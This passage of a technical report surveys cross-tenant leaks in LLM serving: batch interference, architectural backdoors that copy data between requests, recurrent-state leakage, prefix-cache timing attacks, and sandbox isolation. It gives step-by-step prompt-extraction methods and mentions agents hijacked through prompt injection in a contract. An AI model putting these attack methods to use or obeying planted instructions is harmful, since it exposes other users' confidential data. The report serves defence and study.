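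*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that reads the prompt of another user in the same batch. It applies to *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, and submits a guess at the start of the victim's prompt. If the guess is right, the attacker's token and the victim's have the same score, and their order in the batch determines which gets the last place. The attacker runs the batch twice, reversing the order, and checks whether the output for the guess changes in the expected way.

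The attack recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 characters in a list of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per character. The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Yona and colleagues used only Mixtral's first two layers, switched them to expert-choice routing, and limited the text to 27 possible characters. The attacker could also arrange the batch and repeat it with the same victim as often as needed. The researchers considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time.

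Neither attack works on Mixtral as released, because each token gets its own preferred experts and there is no limit on how many tokens an expert can process. Tests of a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also suggest that ordinary routing keeps requests independent. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed differences caused by rounding and found that the model's output was then bit-for-bit identical, whatever else was in the batch.

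But the problem could return as providers look for faster routing. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes guaranteeing each token a few of its preferred experts, then letting it use others that the rest of the batch has already activated. The server runs fewer experts in each pass, but each request's answer then depends, by design, on the other requests in the batch. A provider using such a method could still keep answers from carrying information between domains by putting only one domain's requests in each batch.

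### Backdoors that copy between requests

Someone who can edit a model before the provider installs it can deliberately break the independence of requests in a batch. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to language models to detect a trigger phrase in the attacker's prompt and then copy data from one position in the batch to another. The attacker can then receive the victim's answer or replace it with a different one.

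Copying a victim's answers doesn't reveal the prompt, so Küchler and colleagues altered the computation to make the model repeat the prompt in its output. With the best choice of layer, this worked for 88–100% of test prompts on three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. An attacker who doesn't control the batching can't easily target a particular victim, such as a law firm, but could spy on whoever happened to share a batch with them. The researchers think the main risk comes from third parties who convert or fine-tune models and upload them to public sites.

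Their defence is a program that checks a model before anyone uses it. The program assigns each user a number and follows the data through the model's operations. It stores the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced each value. A value that depends only on user 1 has the pair (1, 1). Combining it with a value from user 2 gives (1, 2), and no later operation can narrow that pair to a single user. If every output depends only on the right user, the program has proved noninterference for that model's graph of operations.

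Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks between requests and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental, and all came from one standard operation for dynamic quantization. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* page defines the operation with a single scale for the whole input. The remaining 1,050 files got neither result. A file first had to pass several earlier steps, including one confirming that the checker had a rule for every operation in the model.

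Each proof applies only to the input sizes tested, so a backdoor could stay inactive until an input of a different size arrived. A provider therefore has to check every variant it deploys, which took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models in the study. The proofs also assume that the server assembles batches and handles the KV cache correctly, and they don't cover timing.

### Making answers independent of batch size

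A model can pass this check and still give slightly different answers in different batches, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. GPUs add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes, since the fastest method for a small batch is often slow for a large one.

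Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason model services give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. The researchers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

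The difference counts as interference even though it passes no text between users. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might use such variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. The variation also makes it harder to test for other leaks, because a change in the output might come from rounding or from another user's data.

A server is *batch-invariant* if nothing about the batch can change a request's output. In a simplified form of Xin and colleagues' definition,

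*F(x, s, B) = F(x, s, B′)* for every *B* and *B′*,

where *F* is the output, *x* is the prompt, *s* is the random seed for sampling, and *B* and *B′* are two states of the batch. A state includes the other requests, the request's position among them, and how much of its prompt came from a cache. The model, hardware and server settings stay fixed. This is noninterference with the random part held constant.

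Thinking Machines Lab kept requests in the same batch independent by making each operation add a request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this method, compared with 26 seconds without it and 55 seconds with an earlier version.

Both vLLM and SGLang now have modes that do this. vLLM's mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. These modes are still slow. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the average time per output token was between 1.67 and 10.3 times that with standard settings, depending on the type of workload.

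Their system, Detent, reduces this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. Many fast methods of addition are already batch-invariant if the server always uses the same one, so Detent only has to keep the choice of method constant. It traces how information about the batch reaches the code that chooses the method, then finds the smallest set of values to hold constant to block that information. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine values were enough. Detent passed all 26 tests of whether the batch affected that model's output, while SGLang with standard settings failed five.

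Another approach is to make every batch the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this by adding padding, so the server does not need to change methods. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape and reports that this adds 5.4–6.9% to the running time, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubles it.

This kind of batch invariance removes only the differences caused by rounding order. Xin and colleagues assume that each output depends mathematically only on its own input, and warn that a quantization scale shared across the batch violates this assumption. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model would violate it too if it filled up, because other requests' tokens could then affect routing. A provider therefore also needs per-token or fixed quantization scales, and routing that treats each request independently.

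### Recurrent state

Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. Every request in a batch has its own state. In one common design, called Gated DeltaNet, the update is

*S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ*,

where *S* is the old state, *S′* is the new one, *I* is the identity matrix, and *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value. The number *α* sets how much of the old state survives, and *β* sets how strongly the new token overwrites what was stored under a similar key. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, but here every token is blended into the same numbers, so a provider can't delete one fact by removing its entry.

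In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much private information the recurrent state retains. They trained a classifier on conversations with known secrets, then gave it a coarse reading of 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in a Qwen3.5-2B state. For people who weren't in the training data, it identified a private fact with four possible values 84–89% of the time. After 24 further turns about public topics, a similar classifier was right 42% of the time, compared with 21% for matching conversations that contained a different fact.

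The researchers also copied the state from one conversation into another. In all 384 tests, this shifted the model's next decision towards an instruction from the first conversation. So if a server started a new session with state left over from an earlier one, one user's instructions could influence another user's answers.

Clearing the state does work here, because it persists after the pass through the model. Fu and colleagues recommend clearing or recomputing it at session boundaries and protecting any saved copy as carefully as the prompt that produced it.

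### What timing and load still reveal

Even if the arithmetic keeps every answer independent, a request can affect how long its batch takes. Fu and colleagues showed this with a mixture-of-experts model that has recurrent state. They ran 15 identical public sessions and one private session in a batch, and gave all 16 the same eight tokens. The public sessions always used the same experts, 1,920 in total across all layers and tokens. Some of the private session's tokens went to different experts because of that session's state, which added between 209 and 465 to the total in one set of tests. The batch generally took longer when this increase was larger.

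The model ran inside a MIG instance on an A100, but the GPU reports power use for the whole chip. An unprivileged account on the host could see from the power readings when each batch finished. The researchers used these times to estimate the ages of 60 fictional authors whose writing was in the private sessions. The average error was 7.8 years when only the recurrent state came from the private text and 9.6 years when the service kept the complete session, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The attacker had to run requests on the victim's session repeatedly and take several minutes of measurements per person. A provider can prevent this attack by accepting requests only from the session's owner and restricting access to power readings.

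An attacker who observes the choice of experts directly can learn much more. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends giving records of these choices the same protection as the text, which means keeping them out of ordinary logs. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how a program on the same machine can observe the choices when the model runs on a CPU. The program first forces all the experts out of memory. After the victim generates a token, the program measures how long each expert takes to load. The experts the victim just used load quickly.

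Even the number of tokens sent to each expert reveals information about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) measured this in a different setting, a system for analysing encrypted DNA. A classifier given only these counts identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding every expert in a layer to the same count reduced this to 8.9% but required 1.38 times as much space for tokens as no padding. Removing the signal completely required 2.71 times as much.

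Batch-invariant modes can create their own timing signal. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of the 11 requests in a batch needed deterministic output, but the whole batch had to use the slower methods, and throughput fell by 56%. Other customers with requests in the batch could easily notice such a drop, so letting customers choose this mode for individual requests reveals when someone chooses it. Using the mode for every request avoids that signal.

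The provider could put the two rival law firms' requests in separate batches. Neither firm's data could then affect the other's arithmetic, even through an undiscovered flaw. However, the GPU would do less work per pass, and queueing delays could still reveal load.

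## Separating prompt caches between tenants

The two law firms' requests can share a prefix cache even when they run in separate batches. If the bidder's firm sends a draft offer and the target's firm sends a prompt with the same opening five minutes later, the server can reuse the computation it cached for that opening.

Two drafts that begin "We offer to buy Harcourt Mills for" share the cached keys and values for that text. If one draft has an extra word at the front, they share none, because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. A stranger who gets a fast first token can therefore infer that somebody recently sent this exact opening, which reveals much more than a question on a similar subject would.

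Caching saves noticeable time when the shared text is long. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive when a 2,119-token prefix was new, and 32.8 milliseconds when the same prefix was in the cache.

An attacker can also guess an unknown prompt one token at a time, because each correct token lengthens the match. This takes at most *V × L* attempts for a secret of *L* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, compared with up to *V^L* for guessing the whole secret at once. In practice, attackers need far fewer because they use a language model to try the most likely tokens first.

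### Recovering a stranger's prompt

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tried this on a chatbot with confidential instructions in its system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Later papers call the attack EarlyBird. The chatbot ran on a local network, using SGLang and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. SGLang matches prompts token by token, so a single correct guess changes the delay, though only by about 0.45 milliseconds on this model according to the researchers' estimate. To test a guess, the attacker follows these steps:

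1. Send 15 irrelevant requests of about 200 tokens each, so that the server evicts its older entries. This takes about five seconds.
2. Send the chatbot an ordinary message, which puts the system prompt back in the cache.
3. Send the text recovered so far plus the guess, ask for one token of output, and time the reply.
4. Compare that time with the time for a prompt ending in a rare token, which should miss the cache.

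With one measurement, the attack identified 88% of cache hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten measurements, it identified 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses. It recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and averaged 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess required timing two prompts ten times each, which gives the reported average of 111.46 queries per token.

At that rate, a 50-token secret would take about 5,600 queries. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) quotes 112.72 queries per token for the same attack, which hardly changes the total. An attacker sending one query a second would need just over an hour and a half, plus time to clear and refill the cache, which the query count excludes.

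This estimate assumes that a language model can predict the text. Song and colleagues stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any position, so an unusual word could end the attack. From the 100 most successful of their 200 target prompts, they recovered only 11.58 tokens on average. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries.

*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which responses return and doesn't need to measure time. SGLang's default scheduler served waiting requests with the longest match in the cache first. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests to fill the server, then several guesses, then more dummies. A correct guess matches as much cached text as the dummies do, so it keeps its place in the queue and returns before the second group. Wrong guesses match one token fewer and return last.

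On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, PromptPeek needed between 18 and 212 guesses per token on average, depending on the type of prompt and what the attacker already knew. The true traffic was much heavier because these counts exclude dummy requests. The server processed up to 16 requests at a time, and the attack requires more than 16 dummies on each side of every round of guesses. The attack succeeded on 95% of prompts when the attacker had no background knowledge and 99% when the attacker knew the template, but Wu and colleagues count partial recoveries as successes. For one template, which asked for a user's details to plan exercise and meals, PromptPeek recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

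vLLM is harder to attack token by token, because of its 16-token blocks. Addagada calculates that guessing 16 unknown tokens together could take about 10⁸³ attempts. But many business prompts come from a template, and an attacker who knows the template only has to guess what fills the gap. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, used this approach against vLLM's prefix cache. In a medical question service, they recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases and a precise description of symptoms in 13.5%. They don't report a comparable number of requests per token.

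Confirming a suspicion takes even less effort, because the attacker doesn't have to recover any of the prompt's text. If both law firms use the same drafting template, the target's firm can put its client's name in the gap and send the prompt once. A hit suggests that someone is already drafting an offer for that company. Song and colleagues demonstrated a similar test with whole documents, using a summarising application built on DeepSeek's commercial service. The attacker had 200 documents and wanted to know which ones another user had uploaded. Sending each document once identified 89% of the uploaded ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. The target's lawyers could run this test with their client's annual report.

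### How server load weakens the signal

Most of these experiments used servers with little other traffic. Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the signal on a vLLM server shared by real users, then added artificial load. Bakar expressed the signal as an effect size, which is the difference between the average delays for a miss and a hit, divided by their typical variation.

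The effect size fell from 0.78 with only the real users present to 0.21 when two programs began sending continuous requests. It was 0.14 with four programs and 0.08 with eight, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance. Bakar found a similar drop, from 3.42 to 0.51, on a vLLM server spread over two GPUs. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence. A weak signal can still leak information. The cached prompt was faster in 79% of paired measurements before the extra load was added and in 63% afterwards. If the measurements are independent, an attacker who takes the majority result of nine pairs under the extra load will be right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as with one pair without it. The attacker can also wait until the server is less busy.

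*CacheSolidarity* reports that cache hits are easier to distinguish with larger models and longer shared text, and harder on faster GPUs, which recompute a missing prefix sooner. Because PromptPeek relies on the order of replies, load affects it differently. The text it recovered stayed about the same length with up to 200 simulated users, then became shorter as the server ran out of memory and evicted the victim's prompt.

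### Salting the cache key

The most direct defence is to make one tenant's entries unreachable to another. vLLM's block hashes form a chain:

*h₀ = H(t₀)*, and *hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tⱼ)* for each later block,

where *tⱼ* is the text of block *j* and *H* is the hash function. The provider can add a *salt*, a secret value *s* that differs between tenants, to the first step:

*h₀ = H(s, t₀)*.

Adding a salt to a prompt's first hash changes every later hash too, so two tenants with different salts get different hashes even for identical prompts, and neither can reuse the other's cache entries. vLLM offers this as a setting called *cache_salt*. SGLang stores prompts in a tree, so a provider can isolate tenants in the same way by giving each one its own root. The provider's server must choose the salt, because a tenant who could supply another tenant's salt could also reach that tenant's entries.

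Salting works however good the attacker's guesses are, as long as the salts stay secret and the hash function is sound. It also stops agents from deliberately signalling through cache hits. A hijacked agent at the bidder's firm can't plant a prompt for the target's firm to find, because the target's requests will never match it.

However, the tenants' salted entries still share the same cache memory. An attacker using PromptPeek checks whether one of their own old guesses is still in the cache to infer whether the server has evicted the victim's prompt. A tenant could use the same check to estimate how much the other tenants are storing. The provider can prevent this by also giving each tenant a fixed quota of cache memory, though part of a quota will sometimes go unused.

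The cost of separate caches depends on whose text each request would have reused. Chu and colleagues measured this in three collections of prompts:

| Collection | Text reused from the same user | Text reused from other users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompts for many separate tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

An agent is most like the second row, because each of its prompts contains the whole previous one. With a separate salt for each tenant, the agent can still reuse the cached text of its earlier prompts. But the tenant cannot reuse text that the provider puts in everyone's prompts, such as the agent's standard instructions and tool descriptions, until one of the tenant's own requests has cached it.

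Published slowdowns vary accordingly. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches for each user increased the time to first token by 2.3–8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) report a median delay 44–46% higher on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in a simulation of 500 users sending public prompts at a total of one request per second. With so many users, each had few earlier requests to reuse, so a service with a few large tenants would probably slow down less.

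### Sharing only some entries

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, tries to recover the lost reuse by sharing only text that contains nothing private. Every new cache entry starts as private to its creator. The server then checks it in the background and makes it shareable if it finds nothing private.

The check has up to three stages. Fixed patterns catch items such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model looks for private details in less regular forms, and the main model decides uncertain cases using the recent conversation. A private entry leaks only if every stage that examines it makes a mistake. The chance of this is

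*P(leak) = a₁ × a₂ × a₃*,

where each *a* is the fraction of private entries that a stage wrongly passes, among those the earlier stages have already missed. On average, SafeKV prevented the attacker from reliably telling hits from misses in more than 94% of test periods. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the delay before the first token by up to 40.6% and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests.

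The guarantee covers only what the checker identifies as private. In long, complicated prompts, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, although strong main models raised it above 90%. The tests used personal information, but confidential details such as a takeover price or a legal strategy may contain no name or account number. To protect them, a law firm's provider would have to add its own rules or mark everything from certain services as private.

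SafeKV also monitors shared entries and makes them private again if their use looks suspicious. It tracks the ratio of different users to total hits for each entry. The paper gives two opposite triggers: a rise in this ratio for an entry that previously had one user, and a ratio that stays low. Anyone reimplementing the safeguard would have to choose one and test it.

CacheSolidarity monitors how users reuse cache entries and doesn't try to classify the text. It records who created each entry and flags a prefix when several users reuse it in a suspicious way. Later requests can't reuse the flagged prefix across users, but everyone can still reuse other shared text. This gave up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating every user's cache. The server has to observe some reuse before it can flag a prefix, so an attacker with one good guess may confirm it before the protection starts.

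To save more time, CacheSolidarity isolates prefixes only when it estimates that an attacker could distinguish hits from misses. In its measurements, the difference between hits and misses nearly disappeared under heavy load. Skipping isolation under load may still be risky, because Bakar found that a small difference remained on a loaded server, and repeated measurements could amplify it.

### Binding the key to an identity

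A salt only separates tenants if the server assigns the right one to each request. In KVGov, Addagada's design, the server calculates it from the identity that the customer has proved by logging in:

*s = HMAC(K, identity)*.

HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the server's secret key *K*. A customer can't produce another customer's salt, and the server can recompute salts instead of storing them. KVGov assumes that the model server receives the customer's true identity. If an agent provider's application calls the model server under one account for both law firms, the firms will get the same salt and share a cache. The application has to pass on a verified identity for each firm, as it does for sessions and database queries.

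Addagada also proposes a way to keep some sharing without inspecting behaviour. Suppose every prompt begins with the same public instructions, and private text starts at block *k*. The server leaves the earlier blocks unsalted and adds the salt at that point:

*hₖ = H(s, hₖ₋₁, tₖ)*.

The salt then carries through to all later blocks, but every tenant can reuse the instructions. For a prompt with 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this method has a delay of 41.2 milliseconds and keeps about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 public tokens, the estimated share falls to about 63%.

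Sharing the cache only for standard instructions is attractive for agents, whose instructions can be long, but the provider must put the boundary between shared and private text in the right place. Private text before the boundary has no protection. Even public instructions can reveal something if only a few tenants use them. For example, a cache hit on the standard instructions for takeover work shows that someone has recently started such work. vLLM's setting salts the whole prompt, so a provider would have to add support for starting the salt later. Addagada measured the timing leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation.

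### Delaying replies to a guesser

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps one shared cache and hides hits only when it detects guessing. An attacker recovering a prompt has to try many continuations of the same opening, whereas an ordinary user rarely does. For each user and each sensitive opening, Mirage therefore keeps a score:

*S′ = γᵗS + w*,

where *S* is the old score, *t* is the time in seconds since the last request, and *γ* is 0.995, so the score fades gradually. The weight *w* is 1 for a continuation this user hasn't tried before and 0 for a repeat. Public openings have no score.

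With the default settings, Mirage delays replies when the score exceeds 1. The first new continuation brings it to exactly 1 and gets a normal reply. A second one soon afterwards brings it to almost 2, which triggers the delays. The model still answers at full speed, but the gateway holds the first token until about 97% of genuine misses would have arrived. It delays the remaining tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them look normal. This makes fast and slow cases look alike, as padding does for a kernel's domain switch, but the GPU can work on other requests during the wait. Mirage also randomises the order of simultaneous replies to defeat attacks that observe the order.

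On the DeepSeek model, an EarlyBird-style attack succeeded against 92.4% of targets without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. Mirage cut the success rate of an attack based on InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and that of an attack that read the order of replies from 68.8% to zero. The delay for public prompts stayed within 1.5% of the delay on an undefended server. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under heavy load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as a server with separate caches. A first request for a sensitive prompt took 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 milliseconds for requests after delays had begun.

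Yan and Zhang also tried to distinguish delayed hits from genuine misses by measuring each candidate 20 times. From the results, they estimated that each further guess reveals at most 0.06 bits. They based this on one kind of test, and a better test might extract more.

Before the delays begin, each logged-in user gets one undelayed guess at each sensitive opening. Yan and Zhang show that this guess is no more likely to find the secret than the attacker's best guess is to be correct. That chance is negligible for a random 20-character password, but substantial if the secret is which of five companies a client wants to buy. Someone with five accounts could try all five names, because Mirage keeps a separate score for each account and pools only anonymous users. A provider can remove the undelayed guess by delaying every sensitive request, but in the Llama test this raised an honest user's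 first delay to 417 milliseconds.

Another weakness is that the score fades. After two quick guesses, it takes about 138 seconds to return to the threshold. Yan and Zhang advise choosing a fading rate slow enough for the score to outlast the victim's cache entry, but Chu and colleagues list commercial caches that keep entries for five minutes, an hour or days. A provider with a long-lived cache would need a much slower rate than the default.

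Mirage may also be exposed to the queueing attack in *Where the Savings Go*, because it doesn't delay a public request that the attacker places behind the guess.

SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage, which share cache entries selectively, are not designed to stop a sender that leaks information on purpose. An attacker who controls an agent at the bidder's firm can give it a list of harmless sentences in advance. The agent sends a sentence to signal a one and omits it to signal a zero, and the attacker tests once whether each sentence is cached. Nothing in these sentences would lead SafeKV to keep them private. If they began differently, CacheSolidarity and Mirage would not detect repeated guesses with the same opening. A provider that wants to stop hijacked agents from communicating this way should use separate caches.

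### Where commercial services draw the boundary

Customers of a commercial model service can test for caching by timing its responses, though they usually can't inspect the cache directly. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical, and the researchers compared its delay with that of an entirely new prompt. They repeated this 250 times and required very strong statistical evidence before reporting a cache.

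They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these a complete stranger could get a hit:

| Service | Who could share a cached prompt in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|
| Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate | Any customer |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, at OpenAI and Microsoft Azure | Any customer |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Users in the same organisation |
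| DeepSeek Chat | The same user only, according to DeepSeek |

The organisation boundary matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding service, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching and comparison. The researchers couldn't recover prompts token by token from the providers' services because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token.

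A service may have a cache even if this audit didn't detect one. DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits, but the audit's timing test found no difference. Song and colleagues did find a timing difference at DeepSeek with documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, where caching saves more time.

Providers can change these boundaries at any time, so before relying on one, a customer should check whether the current documentation says caches are separated by organisation, by a smaller unit such as a workspace or project, or by individual user. An organisation boundary separates the model company's direct customers, but it does not separate the two law firms if their agent provider uses one account with the model company for both. Song and colleagues' document test exploited this arrangement in an application that sent every user's files through one DeepSeek account. The agent provider can avoid the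 problem by opening a separate organisation for each firm, or a separate workspace or project if the model company separates caches at that level.

### Caches that return stored answers

Some services add a *semantic cache*, which stores finished answers and returns them when someone asks a similar question. The server converts each question into an embedding and compares it with those of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the server returns the stored answer without running the language model. A hit takes a fraction of a second, while a miss can take several seconds, so the difference is much easier to measure than with a prefix cache. An attacker can also get a hit without knowing the victim's exact words.

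Song and colleagues tested an attack on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The attacker tried to learn whether a named person had a particular medical condition, and the victim could phrase the request in many ways. The attacker detected 81.4% of the matching requests with one question and 95.4% with five differently worded questions. Using five questions also produced a false alarm 15.2% of the time when the victim had asked about the same person and a different condition. Zheng and colleagues attacked a legal advice service with a semantic cache and recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of queries, depending on the area of law.

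Salting the hash doesn't help, because the server searches for nearby embeddings rather than an exact match. Song and colleagues suggest replacing names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before the search, then restoring them in the answer. This added about 6 milliseconds, or 4% of the time for a hit. Like SafeKV's checker, this method can miss confidential business information that doesn't look like personal data.

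Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to count how many different subjects a user asks about within a narrow area. In a test with ten possible medical topics, the attacker identified the right one 96–99% of the time without the defence and 4–13% with it; random guessing would be right 10% of the time. But delaying a stored answer doesn't change its text. If the target's firm asks a question close to one from the bidder's firm, it could receive an answer written for the bidder, including details that the target's firm never supplied. A separate index for each tenant prevents both this and the timing leak, because the search never reaches the other firm's questions.

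## Isolating code sandboxes and the services behind them

Separate prompt caches keep the two law firms' data apart while the model reads their documents. But an agent also writes and runs code, for example to compare two drafts or total the figures in a spreadsheet. Providers run this code in a sandbox, and much of the engineering effort goes into stopping the code from breaking out. In the leak between ChatGPT accounts that Check Point researchers reported in September 2026, the data left through a service that both accounts' sandboxes could use, without any code breaking out of its sandbox.

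### What neighbouring sandboxes share

The lightest kind of sandbox is a separate region of memory inside one running program. *isolated-vm*, a library for Node.js, gives each piece of untrusted JavaScript its own instance of Google's V8 engine, but all the instances run in one process. In August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security*, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in the library, which developers were downloading nearly a million times a week. The flaw could let code escape to the host, and the maintainers have fixed it.

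A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system limits to certain files, processes and network connections. All containers on a host share its kernel. Linux offers programs several hundred system calls, and a flaw in one that a container can reach may let code in that container take over the host and every other container on it.

*gVisor*, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls. When an agent's code makes a call, gVisor intercepts it and does the work itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker usually has to break gVisor and then find a flaw in those host calls. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some programs don't run at all because gVisor doesn't support every call.

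*Firecracker*, which AWS wrote for its own cloud services, runs microVMs. Each microVM has its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization features keep its memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only their own virtual machine. To escape it, they need a flaw in Firecracker, which emulates only a few simple devices, or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

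| Sandbox | What each tenant gets | Software that neighbours share |
|---|---|---|
| V8 instance | Its own memory for JavaScript objects | One process and the host's kernel |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | Its own kernel, running as a program | The part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own kernel and virtual devices | KVM and the rest of the host's kernel beneath it |

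Whichever sandbox they use, workloads on the same machine still share its processor caches and memory bus, and sometimes a GPU, so timing channels through that hardware remain.

Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products, according to Willison (2026). Claude.ai runs code on a hosted service and uses gVisor to isolate it. Claude Code uses restrictions built around the user's operating system, and Claude Cowork runs a full virtual machine on the user's computer. On a personal computer there may be no other tenant, so the sandbox mainly protects the user's files from the agent.

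### Creating, reusing and destroying a sandbox

A hosted sandbox usually starts as a copy of an *image*, a fixed set of files containing an operating system and common tools. The provider attaches the sandbox to a session, adds that session's documents and credentials, and then sends it the agent's commands. The sandbox accumulates the tenant's data as the session continues.

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes the life cycle of the microVMs in AgentCore, Amazon's agent-hosting service. A session is active while the microVM handles a request or a background task, and idle between requests, when it keeps its context. AWS ends the session and its microVM after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, or sooner if it judges the session unhealthy. A lawyer who returns an hour later with the same session identifier gets a new environment, so the agent must have saved anything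 it still needs outside the old microVM.

These statements are AWS's description of its own service, not test results. A customer can check some of them by leaving a marked file and a background process in a session, letting the session expire, then calling the same identifier again and looking for both. That check can't show whether the host wiped the memory before giving it to somebody else, as AWS says it does.

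AgentCore also has a newer option that runs agents on ordinary virtual servers in the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* warns that this option has a different security model from the microVMs. InfoQ (2026) describes AWS's example, in which several specialised agents share a directory of code, tests and documentation. This setup would suit agents working on one legal matter. AWS also encourages customers to let an agent in a microVM hand long jobs to workers on these servers. If both law firms' agents handed work to the same worker and directory, their separate microVMs would no longer keep the firms' documents apart.

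Starting a new sandbox takes time, so a provider may want to reuse an old one. Reuse is safe for confidentiality if the next session belongs to the same domain, because that session is allowed to see whatever the last one left. To reuse a sandbox across domains, the provider would have to find and remove every trace, including temporary files, background processes, scheduled jobs and changed settings, some of which the previous tenant's code may have hidden on purpose. Destroying the sandbox is easier and more reliable, for the same reason that the microreset clears a processor core by default instead of working from a list.

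Reusing a sandbox can be dangerous even within one domain. Suppose the bidder's agent reads a malicious contract and obeys an instruction in it to edit its shell's startup file. Every later task in that sandbox will run the attacker's commands, even if the contract is no longer in the agent's context. A provider that expects such attacks should start a new sandbox after any task that read untrusted text, and copy over only the finished documents.

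A provider can still avoid the wait for a new sandbox by starting some in advance. A sandbox that has never been assigned to a tenant contains nothing confidential, so the provider can assign it to any tenant, but only once.

### What a snapshot copies

Providers can also save a running virtual machine as a *snapshot*, which records its memory, processor registers and device state. They can then create a sandbox by restoring a copy, which skips the usual startup and resumes from the point where the snapshot was taken.

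Everything in the original's memory is now in every copy, including the state of its random-number generators. A typical generator keeps a hidden state *s*. Each time a program asks for a number, the generator returns *g(s)* and replaces *s* with *f(s)*, where *f* and *g* are fixed functions. Two copies that start from the same *s* therefore produce the same sequence,

*g(s), g(f(s)), g(f(f(s))), …*

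until one of them mixes in fresh randomness. Suppose the provider restores one snapshot for each law firm, and the first thing each agent does is generate a key to encrypt a file. Both may get the same key. Someone at the target's firm could then decrypt the bidder's file with their own key, without having attacked the bidder's sandbox at all.

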